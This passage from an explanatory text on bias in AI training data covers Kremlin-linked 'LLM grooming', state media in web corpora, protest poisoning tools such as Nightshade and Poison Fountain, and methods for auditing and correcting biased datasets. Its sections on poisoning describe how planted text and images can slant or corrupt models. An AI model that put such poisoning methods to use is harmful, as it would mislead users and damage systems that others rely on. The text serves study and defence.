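Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*HKS Misinformation Review*, 2025). They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. Almost all these citations were in answers to very specific questions on subjects that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such gaps "data voids" and argue that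 the chatbots cited the network because they found little else. They also criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions and not publishing all of them.

The reply is persuasive about the 33%, but a data void does not rule out manipulation, since someone trying to influence chatbots might well target such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues answer that a campaign to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not others have covered the subject. Their study is small, as they acknowledge, and all its questions were in English.

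Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "LLM grooming". Alyukov and colleagues call it a form of data poisoning. Sadeghi has since defined it as publishing low-credibility content at scale so that it becomes part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", a definition that also covers planted search results. Neither audit can show whether the network has changed a model through training, because the chatbots could also search the web.

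Later audits have found very different rates. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested topics, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or disputed claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from another Russian organisation. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rejected them (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises a larger study in which leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier audits had suggested, and least of all on general questions about Ukraine.

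These results can all be right, because an audit's questions are a sample and can be biased like any other. Suppose chatbots repeat false claims 70% of the time on subjects with no reliable coverage and 1% of the time on everything else. If 2% of people's questions are about those subjects, about 2.4% of all answers will contain false claims (0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 1%). An audit with questions only about those subjects would report 70%, which is also useful to know but doesn't describe what an ordinary user would see.

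The language of a question also affects which sources an AI assistant cites. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four assistants for *LLM grooming, measured* (2026). The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. A citation doesn't mean the assistant agreed with the source. The share did not rise before the election, which suggests that the differences come mainly from how the assistants choose sources.

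So far, the network's influence through search on thinly covered topics is much better established than any influence on models through training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl and reported further signs that models had been trained on them. But pages in Common Crawl still have to pass a developer's filters, and they then compete with other text on the same subject.

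### State media in the training data

Ordinary state media is a better-documented influence on training. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large open corpora of web text for state media, counting independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. State media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English text, but 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur. More than half of the state-media pages in those two languages came from government-controlled outlets.

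The share of English state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied outlets' 2025 classifications to every year, but with the 2022 classifications the share still rose from 33% to 82%. They attribute the most recent jump to publishers opting out of crawling, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

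An independent broadcaster may have good reasons to keep its work from AI companies, but doing so introduces selection bias and leaves models with a more slanted sample. If a crawl contains 60 government-controlled pages and 40 independent ones, and 80% of the independent pages disappear, the controlled share rises from 60% to 88% even though no government has published anything new.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects what models say. The researchers first searched a large open corpus for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases. A small share of the whole corpus can therefore be a large share of the text on one subject, and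 that larger share matters more for whether a model is slanted on the subject.

They then continued the pretraining of an open model, Llama 2, on these articles. After 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. The experiment is good evidence that such articles can slant a model's answers, but it probably overstates the effect of each article, because ordinary pretraining mixes them with far more other text.

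Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training data is secret. When they asked the models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described a government more favourably in its national language where the press was less free. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of state media. Where a government controls the press, citizens may censor themselves and critical pages may never appear online, which also reduces criticism in the training data.

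In *state media llm*, one of the researchers reran the main studies on current models. The results held, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how favourable the answers were. The newer models had also memorised more phrases from Chinese state media.

Governments wrote most of this material for people, and the models learned from it because it was free and plentiful, so it could have influenced AI without anyone planning it. Waight and colleagues worry that this influence now gives governments another reason to control the press.

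### Artists and protesters

Some people plant data to protect their own work or to obstruct AI companies. Nightshade, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to an artist's pictures before they go online. A person still sees a dog in an altered picture of a dog, but a model that trains on enough of these pictures may draw something else when asked for one. Its makers say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed art so that companies will choose to pay for licenses.

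*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days. In its makers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a model's response to one prompt. A small number can be enough because even a large image collection may contain few pictures of any one subject. Later studies found that such protection weakens when developers adapt their training or process the images first, for example by enlarging them. Artists therefore can't rely on it, though it may still make more work for developers.

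Poison Fountain, a more radical project that began in January 2026, supplies website owners with a stream of faulty code and text to serve to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the group calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says in its statement that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed source told *The Register* that the group's members work for major American AI companies.

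Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its outputs and checked a sample by hand. They found defects such as broken logic or commands that don't exist in 66.5% of the code samples. They then ran the code through a public set of code filters, which kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the software-sharing site GitHub. The filters test whether code looks like code, not whether it works. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text passed, depending on the filter.

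However, very little of this output has reached the archives that developers use. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 captures from the service's own feed in six monthly crawls by Common Crawl. They did not train a model on the output, so its effect on models is unknown. Affecting a model would probably take far more text than the 250 documents in the backdoor study, because the errors vary and the training data also contains a great deal of correct code.

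The Reddit community behind the rabies story has about 46,000 followers and describes itself as a place to discuss data poisoning and AI scrapers. AdNews calls it a misinformation group. Reddit told AdNews that it has taken no action because the posts are clearly satire. Readers on Reddit can see the joke, but a search summary may repeat the claim without the context. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that brands use much the same methods, which they call optimisation, to appear in AI answers.

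Supporters of these protests can argue that nobody has to train on the protesters' pages, and that companies which take work without permission accept the risk. The main objection is that the protests could harm third parties. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned of "a huge risk of collateral damage". If Poison Fountain succeeded, for instance, a hospital might install faulty software written with a model's help. The objection applies less to Nightshade, which mainly affects those who copy the altered pictures and the people who use their image generators.

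Blocking crawlers avoids this harm, and more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do so by July 2025. But blocking has also made independent news disappear from the crawls.

### Slants that developers choose

The people who build a dataset have the most influence over it. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes how a model's region of origin affects its answers through the choice of training data, the languages it supports and the rules for moderating its output. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these caused a particular answer.

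In China, the government requires some of these choices. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that extend the country's online censorship to language models and oblige companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, developers should also sample each data source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes some political speech. A model can therefore avoid a subject because its developer trained it to refuse, or because its training data contained little about it. The second cause is harder to detect and reverse, since a user can't prompt a model to provide information it never learned.

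The rerun of Waight and colleagues' study suggests that Chinese developers' choices add to the effect of the web text. Models from other countries tended to favour the Chinese government mainly when answering in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so strongly in English too, and was the most favourable of the nine models in both languages. The comparison can't show whether the developer did this through pretraining data or later fine-tuning.

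European developers also remove text for political reasons. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)* describes an open model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that the Pravda network and similar operations have deliberately distorted the Russian-language web, and that unfiltered data would teach the model hate speech and justifications for the war against Ukraine. They also cite the Latvian media regulator's restrictions on websites linked to Russian state media.

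Both cases involve official decisions about which sources are acceptable, so a critic could call both censorship. But TildeOpen's developers chose their filter and explained it publicly, and other companies in Europe are free to train on the text it removed. Chinese companies have to comply. A reader who distrusts European governments would still want to check which sources the filter removed and whether they included ordinary Russian journalism.

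Other developers change the balance of data, or of a model's output, to correct stereotypes. OpenAI had a clear target when it filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The filter removed more pictures of women than of men, so OpenAI gave the remaining pictures different weights to restore the original balance. The target is less clear when the original data is unequal. For pictures of engineers, a developer could aim for the share of women in the training images, the share in the profession, or half, depending on what it thinks the pictures are for.

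Such a correction can introduce new errors, as it did in Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Gemini drew America's founders and German soldiers of the Nazi era as people of various races. Google apologised and paused the feature. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

Similar pictures appear as an example in the US order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers, and says developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing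 documents such as the standing instructions they give a model.

Supporters argue that the government should not pay for tools that put a hidden agenda ahead of the facts, that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that the order covers only federal purchases. Critics answer that an order that condemns one set of views by name is not neutral, and that companies may change their models for everyone to protect government contracts. They also doubt that anyone can measure neutrality well enough to enforce it. The evidence supports that doubt. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left after training only on true and false statements, and different tests of political lean give different results. The demand for disclosure is easier to defend, because people can agree that a slant should be disclosed without agreeing on what counts as one.

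### What separates curation from planted bias

A correction and an attack can involve the same number of false records and each reverse one decision, so these counts don't distinguish them. In the loan example, a saboteur who invents 81 defaulters with strong files makes the learner refuse everyone in group B. A lender who wants to help the group can invent 81 repaid loans for its members with weak files. Those members then have 141 repaid loans against 140 defaults, so the learner accepts them all.

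Purpose is hard to verify and doesn't guarantee a good result, although most people would judge the two by it. For example, about 70% of the newly accepted borrowers would default, and some might have been better off without the loan. The Pravda network's owners and the engineers behind Poison Fountain presumably believe in their causes too.

Whether deliberate bias had consent depends on whose consent counts. AI companies did not agree to train on altered pictures, but many artists never agreed to have their work used for training. The people who will use the model have usually not agreed to the slant, whether a propagandist or the developer introduced it.

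Disclosure is the most practical test, because outsiders can check whether a bias was disclosed. Asking whether the bias would still work if everyone knew about it also separates the cases fairly well. A backdoor would fail because the developer would remove it, and propaganda loses much of its force when readers know who wrote it. The lender could announce its 81 invented loans and still use them, though its investors might object. Nightshade's makers have told everyone what it does, and the threat may work better because it is public.

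Disclosing a deliberate bias is enough only when people can choose another model or challenge the one they use. China publishes its rules on AI content, but its censorship still works because companies must obey the rules and many users can't easily access a foreign model.

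## Detecting bias, documenting it, and what the law requires

When nobody discloses a bias, an auditor has to look for it in the data, but different causes can produce the same data. In the loan example, suppose the auditor's table shows that 98 of group B's 200 borrowers with strong files repaid, as did 42 of the 200 with weak files, for a total of only 140 out of 400 (35%). At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly.

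| What happened in group B | Strong files, truly repaid | Weak files, truly repaid | True base rate | Best decision on strong files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records are correct | 98 of 200 (49%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 35% | Refuse |
| Branches recorded 30% of repaid loans as defaults | 140 of 200 (70%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 50% | Lend |
| Branches lost the files of 46% of repaid loans | 182 of 284 (64%) | 78 of 236 (33%) | 50% | Lend |

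Refusing everyone in B is the most accurate rule only if the records are correct. The auditor can't tell from the table whether they are, but outside information would help. If the branches mislabelled repaid loans, an auditor who checked 100 of B's 260 recorded defaults against bank statements would find about 23 that borrowers had repaid. If the branches lost files, a list of every loan the bank issued would contain 120 more borrowers from B than the table does.

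### What a consistency check can rule out

An auditor can sometimes rule out an explanation without outside records. Favier and colleagues combined each type of bias with an assumption about the undistorted world and worked out what the recorded data would have to look like. One assumption is that both groups have the same base rate. Another is that people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome, regardless of group.

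They illustrate the method with an invented dataset of 100 people.

| Degree | Men with a good label | Women with a good label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Suppose men and women deserve good labels equally often, and the difference comes only from wrong labels. Suppose also that the chance of an error depends only on a person's sex and true label, and that errors are too rare to reverse the labels' meaning. Every man with a doctorate has a good label, so no man who deserved a good label got a bad one. No man with a bachelor's degree has a good label, so no man who deserved a bad label got a good one. The men's true rate of good labels must therefore be 71%.

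Among women with doctorates, 67% have good labels, so the errors can have removed at most a third of the good labels that women deserved. Since 10 is two-thirds of 15, at most 15 of the 37 women (41%) deserved a good label. That is well below 71%, so wrong labels can't be the explanation if the base rates are equal.

In general, the method gives a range for each group's true base rate:

lowest possible rate = 1 − (share with bad labels / highest such share for any feature value)

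highest possible rate = share with good labels / highest such share for any feature value

If the groups' ranges don't overlap, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the groups have equal base rates and the labels are wrong. In the audited loan table, the ranges overlap (29% to 71% for A and 18% to 71% for B), so the auditor can't rule it out.

The conclusion about the 100 people changes under the other assumption, that men and women with the same degree are equally deserving. Wrong labels could then explain the data, because the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's at every degree. The data can't show which assumption is reasonable, so the auditor has to decide.

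Missing records are even harder to exclude as an explanation. Favier and colleagues proved that if the base rates are equal, some pattern of selection can always explain the data. For the 100 people, a good record's chance of surviving, divided by a bad record's, would have to be 6.75 times as high for men as for women. Someone who knew how the data was collected might find this absurd, but no one could rule it out from the numbers alone.

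These checks also require exact rates, which real samples don't provide. If borrowers with the same file repay equally often in A and B, missing records would multiply B's odds of repayment by the same number for strong and weak files. In the audited table, B's odds are 41% of A's for strong files and 62% for weak ones. This difference doesn't rule out missing records, because with only 400 borrowers in B, chance would produce one at least as large about one time in nine.

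### Which biases do the most harm

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown causes by adding a bias themselves. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, did this with seven datasets, five of tabular records and two of medical images. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's good labels to bad ones. They also measured how well the remaining features revealed the group, then tested the models on unaltered data.

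The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. In the last column, 0.5 means the other features give no information about a person's group, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

| Prediction and groups | No added bias | Group removed from training | 20% of good labels changed | All good labels changed | Strength of proxies |
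|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rate, by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Credit, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

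Under-representation did less harm than people usually assume. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group's training records made no statistically significant difference in any row. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in two rows and narrowed it in one. Changing 20% of the good labels significantly widened the gap in four rows. These results are for logistic regression, a simple standard method, and for the two image networks. Two other methods gave broadly similar results on the tables of records.

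Wrong labels did the most damage where proxies were strong, and the loan example suggests why. Suppose the branches mislabel 30% of B's repaid loans, but the lender deletes the group column and has no proxies for group. Of the 800 strong files in A and B, 518 (65%) are then recorded as repaid, so the learner still lends to everyone with a strong file. It refuses group B only if it can tell the groups apart. In the employment data, where proxies were weak, wrong labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies for sex from the income data one by one, the wrong labels widened the gap less and less.

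A further test combined missing people with wrong labels. With 20% of the good labels changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training produced a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight rows. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that omission may sometimes be preferable. The evidence is weak, because only the result for marital status clearly exceeded the variation between runs.

The untouched test data may also have been biased. The reoffending data, for example, comes from the COMPAS dispute and may partly reflect whom the police arrest. The experiments therefore measure only the effect of the added bias.

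### One number for each bias

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a Data Bias Profile, a short summary of a dataset with a separate measure for each of the three biases. A developer can calculate it without unbiased data.

The measure of under-representation is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share. In the loan example, this is 75% − 25%, or 50 percentage points, which the developer has to compare with the population the model will serve. The last column of the table gives the measure for proxies. On that measure, the three facts about district, pay and phone in the earlier version of the loan example would score 0.94.

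The measure for label bias is more complicated. It uses the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with a good label above one with a bad label. Write P(A+ > B−) for this chance when the good label belongs to someone in A and the bad one to someone in B. Then

separation difference = ½ × [P(A+ > B−) − P(B+ > A−) + P(A+ > A−) − P(B+ > B−)]

Suppose the lender scores each borrower by the recorded repayment rate for that group and type of file. In the original loan table, all four chances are 0.70 (counting ties as half), so the separation difference is zero. In the audited table, the chances are 0.88, 0.49, 0.70 and 0.65, in the order of the formula, so the separation difference is 0.22.

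When Ceccon and colleagues added one type of bias at a time, the measure for that bias rose and the others stayed roughly level in nearly every dataset. The exception was the reoffending data, where the separation difference hardly responded to wrong labels. The profile also helped predict whether a repair would work. In the income data, it showed strong proxies for marital status, and removing the strongest one greatly reduced unfairness for that attribute. The same repair barely changed unfairness in the employment data.

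However, the measure for label bias has the auditor's problem too. Its value for the audited loan table is 0.22 whether the branches mislabelled loans or group B really repaid 35% of them. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from accurate data about groups that differ. They also give no thresholds for how much bias is too much, so the profile is more useful for comparing datasets than for approving one.

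### Whether the results apply to larger models

Ceccon and colleagues did not test language models. Their finding about under-representation probably depends on the groups needing similar rules. In the original loan table, a model trained only on A would treat B correctly, because strong files mean the same thing in both groups. It would do badly on B in the version where strong files in B signal heavy debt. Dialects are a more extreme case, since a language model can't learn all the grammar of another dialect from text in standard English.

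The finding about labels seems more likely to apply. Ratings can be biased against a dialect, and a dialect is a strong proxy, so the same combination can arise. But a rater's choice between two answers differs from a repayment record, so these experiments don't show how large the effect would be.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups first for testing, because without such test data developers may not discover that a model fails those groups. They also recommend comparing several possible labels, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias in the health-cost model.

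### What documentation adds

Documentation can supply some of the outside information that the auditor needs. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to standard questions about its purpose, whom it includes, how its creators collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and which uses are unsuitable. A datasheet for the loan records could show that some branches log a default after one late day, so the auditor would know which labels to check.

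A provenance record lists where each part of a dataset came from, who changed it and when, and which model wrote any synthetic text. It would help trace deleted loan files, a poisoned batch or synthetic text from a model with an unwanted trait. Someone who deliberately biases a dataset can also falsify its documentation, so the record's reliability depends on the people and systems that keep it.

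There is good evidence that documenting a dataset can reveal faults. When Dodge and colleagues documented a web corpus after its release, they discovered how much African American English the blocklist had removed. Evidence about routine practice is less encouraging. In a 2024 study of 7,433 dataset descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou found that the section on considerations for use, which covers biases and limitations, had the least content. Neither result shows whether developers who fill in datasheets go on to build fairer models. Ceccon and colleagues point out that most documentation schemes ask for descriptions in words, which makes datasets hard to compare, and they suggest adding measures like their own.

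### The AI Act's rules on data

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, will make some of this work compulsory. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so they would cover the loan model. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. Several of the Act's provisions correspond to faults in the earlier examples.

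| Provision | What the provider must address | Fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(b) | How it collected the data and where the data came from | Missing loan files |
| Article 10(2)(c) | Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | A blocklist that removes a dialect |
| Article 10(2)(d) | Assumptions about what the data measures | Health costs used in place of illness |
| Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Biases that could harm health, safety or rights, or cause illegal discrimination | A model that refuses everyone in group B |
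| Article 15(4) | Biased outputs that influence later inputs, in systems that keep learning | Patrols that generate their own crime records |
| Article 15(5) | Attacks on the training data | 41 deliberately changed labels |

Article 10(3) also requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for its purpose. An accurate and representative record of an unequal world could meet that standard, but the provider would still have to examine it for bias under Article 10(2)(f). If Ceccon and colleagues are right about labels, the duty to examine what the data measures may matter more than the better-known requirement that the data be representative.

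Article 11 of the Act also requires providers to prepare technical documentation before they put a high-risk system on the market. Under an annex, this includes datasheets on where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. These documents are for regulators and official assessors, so a rejected borrower would not normally see them. A separate rule requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content.

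Article 10 does not set numerical limits or choose a fairness measure. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the practical detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. But the standards are late, and *Standardised bias?* explains that the earlier approved documents on bias and data quality were only technical recommendations or specifications. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards bodies, agreed on exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

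DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, lists a draft standard on managing bias for November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and in models, including bias that is "unwanted" according to a specification set by the provider or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). If the final standard keeps that wording, a company's own specification will help determine which biases the company has to treat.

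### Sensitive data as a tool for finding bias

A lender that has deleted the group column can't calculate separate acceptance rates for A and B. European data protection law makes it hard to keep some of the information needed, because it gives special protection to data on race, health, religion and certain other subjects, though not sex or age.

An exception in the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the exception and moved it from Article 10 to Article 4a. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the protected data, keep it from other parties, record their reasons for using it, and delete it once they have corrected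 the bias or the retention period ends.

The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but did not require them to look for bias. The National Law Review reports that, before the Omnibus was adopted, European data protection authorities had recommended limiting such use to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards.

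The safeguards protect people whose data could be misused, but they may also make bias harder to monitor. A lender might struggle to share the records with an outside auditor, since other parties are not allowed to access them. If the lender deletes the data after correcting a bias, it may have to collect the data again to check a retrained model.

### Poisoning, and duties that start later

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or of pretrained components. This would cover an outsider who changes loan labels. It fits less well when a developer deliberately slants its own data, because the developer is not a third party. Article 10's duties on bias could still apply in that case.

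The Omnibus also added a rule for high-risk systems that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. These systems count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy certain conditions in that Act. How well this protects against poisoning will depend on whether companies and assessors treat training data as part of the product's security.

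These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The stated reasons were that the standards and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so a lender can start looking for bias before the law requires it.

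The delay may affect some systems for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender could therefore put a biased model into service in November 2027 and avoid the data duties for as long as it made no significant design changes. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

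### The American approach

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 10. Its discrimination laws mostly regulate how employers, lenders and landlords treat people, whatever data they used. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral rules that disadvantage one group. Much dataset bias takes this form, since a model can reject members of a group without being instructed to. Federal credit rules also generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages and lenders' tests of their own compliance.

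Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Such an audit could reveal that a tool selects 50% of one group and 25% of another. To find out whether wrong labels, missing records or past exclusion caused the gap, the auditor would also need to know how the employer collected its data.

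## Which correction undoes which accidental bias

Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) estimate in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers have proposed hundreds of methods over 15 years for repairing the gaps that audits find between groups, and warn that a method that works in one context may not suit another. Each method changes the data before training, the training itself, or the model's output. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) uses the same division.

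Corrections can be tested on two damaged versions of the loan example, because the original table gives the true outcomes. In one version, branches lost the records of 60% of group B's repaid loans, which is selection bias. In the other, branches recorded 30% of group B's repaid loans as defaults, which is label bias. In both cases the learner rejects everyone in B, although the best rule is still to lend to people with strong files in both groups.

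### One method for each stage

Reweighting counts some records more heavily than others during training. In a method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, each record gets the weight

weight = (records in the group × records with the label) / (all records × records in the group with that label)

Each record's weight is the number of records with its group and label that the data would contain if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. After the files went missing, 1,480 records remain. Of these, 280 belong to group B, 680 show a repaid loan, and 80 do both. A repaid loan in B therefore gets a weight of (280 × 680) / (1,480 × 80), or 1.61. A default in B gets a weight of 0.76.

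| Group B after selection | Repaid | Defaulted | Repaid, weighted | Defaulted, weighted | Learner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 56 | 60 | 90 | 45 | Lend |
| Weak files | 24 | 140 | 39 | 106 | Refuse |

The weights in group A are close to 1, and decisions there stay the same. The learner is back to the right rule.

Training under a fairness constraint restricts which rules the learner may choose, without changing the data. Under equal opportunity, the learner looks for the rule with the fewest recorded errors among those that give both groups the same true positive rate.

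| Rule, after selection | Recorded errors | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files in A, nobody in B | 440 | 70% | 0% | No |
| Strong files in both groups | 444 | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Nobody | 680 | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Everybody | 800 | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The best allowed rule is the right one, and it looks only four errors worse than the rule that shuts out group B.

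Separate thresholds change the output of a finished model. Suppose the lender's model scores borrowers by their recorded chance of repaying. After selection, strong files score 70% in A and 48% in B, and weak files score 30% and 15%. A single cut-off of 50% refuses everyone in B. Hardt and colleagues' method calculates each group's true positive rate at every cut-off and picks the pair that equalises the rates with the fewest errors. If no pair matches exactly, it switches between two cut-offs at random. Here, any cut-off for B between 15% and 48% works. The lender doesn't have to retrain the model and could use one it bought. But it has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and asking may be illegal.

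These methods can produce the same decisions. Favier and colleagues point out that undoing either bias raises or lowers all the scores in a group without changing their order, so it has the same effect as moving that group's cut-off. How far to move it can't be determined from the damaged data.

Jiang and Nachum favour reweighting because it leaves every label and feature as recorded, whereas altering them could legally count as training on falsified data. Their method repeatedly trains a model, compares acceptance rates across groups, and raises the weight of good labels in any group the model accepts too rarely. They object to constraints because acceptance rates change in jumps, so developers have to use smooth approximations, which can make training unstable.

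### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

People usually expect a fairness constraint to cost some accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when it does the opposite, by stopping the learner from fitting a fault in the data. They made strong assumptions:

- The best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, so the base rates are equal.
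- Its mistakes are spread evenly, so a strong file is as likely to mislead as a weak one.
- Group A's records are correct, and the faults in B's depend only on the true outcome.
- The learner has unlimited data and can tell the groups apart.

The loan example meets all of these except unlimited data, and its counts stand in for exact proportions.

Let b be group B's share of the population and e the share of people for whom the best rule is wrong. Let k₁ and k₀ be the chances that a repaid loan and a default in B stay in the data, and m the chance that branches mislabel a repaid loan that stays. Blum and Stangl proved that training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

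(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b[(1 − e)(1 − 2m)k₁ − ek₀] > 0

(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b[(1 − e)k₀ − e(1 − 2m)k₁] > 0

The first condition makes the best rule look better than refusing everybody, and the second makes it look better than accepting everybody. They are enough because, under the constraint, a learner that keeps a good rule in A has to accept the same share of recorded good borrowers in B.

In both damaged versions of the loan example, the left side of the first condition is 0.295. Multiplying this by the 800 people with strong files gives 236. Counting gives the same result, since lending to strong files avoids 240 recorded errors in A and adds 4 in B, compared with refusing everybody. Even if the branches mislabelled nearly all of B's repaid loans, lending to its 200 people with strong files could add at most 200 errors, fewer than the 240 avoided in A. If B were as large as A, lending there could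 add as many as 600 errors, and the learner might then refuse everyone in both groups. The correction therefore relies on the group with sound data being large enough.

Blum and Stangl's main table compares three corrections.

| Correction | Selection bias | Label bias | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training under equal opportunity | Works, under the conditions above | Works, under the conditions above | Works, under the conditions above |
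| Training under equalized odds | Works, under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |

Most of these results occur because a constraint can't lead to the right rule if the right rule seems to violate it. The next table shows what an auditor would measure for the right rule using the damaged records.

| Measured on the right rule | Group A | Group B after selection | Group B after label errors |
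|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| Share accepted | 50% | 41% | 50% |

The true positive rate doesn't change, because each fault removes the same proportion of repaid loans from strong files as from weak ones. Label errors do raise the false positive rate, so the correct rule no longer satisfies equalized odds. If the lender may decide some cases by lottery, the rule that satisfies equalized odds with the fewest recorded errors treats B correctly but refuses 7% of strong files in A and accepts 16% of weak ones. The clerical mistakes in B's files therefore lower accuracy in A from 70% to 65%.

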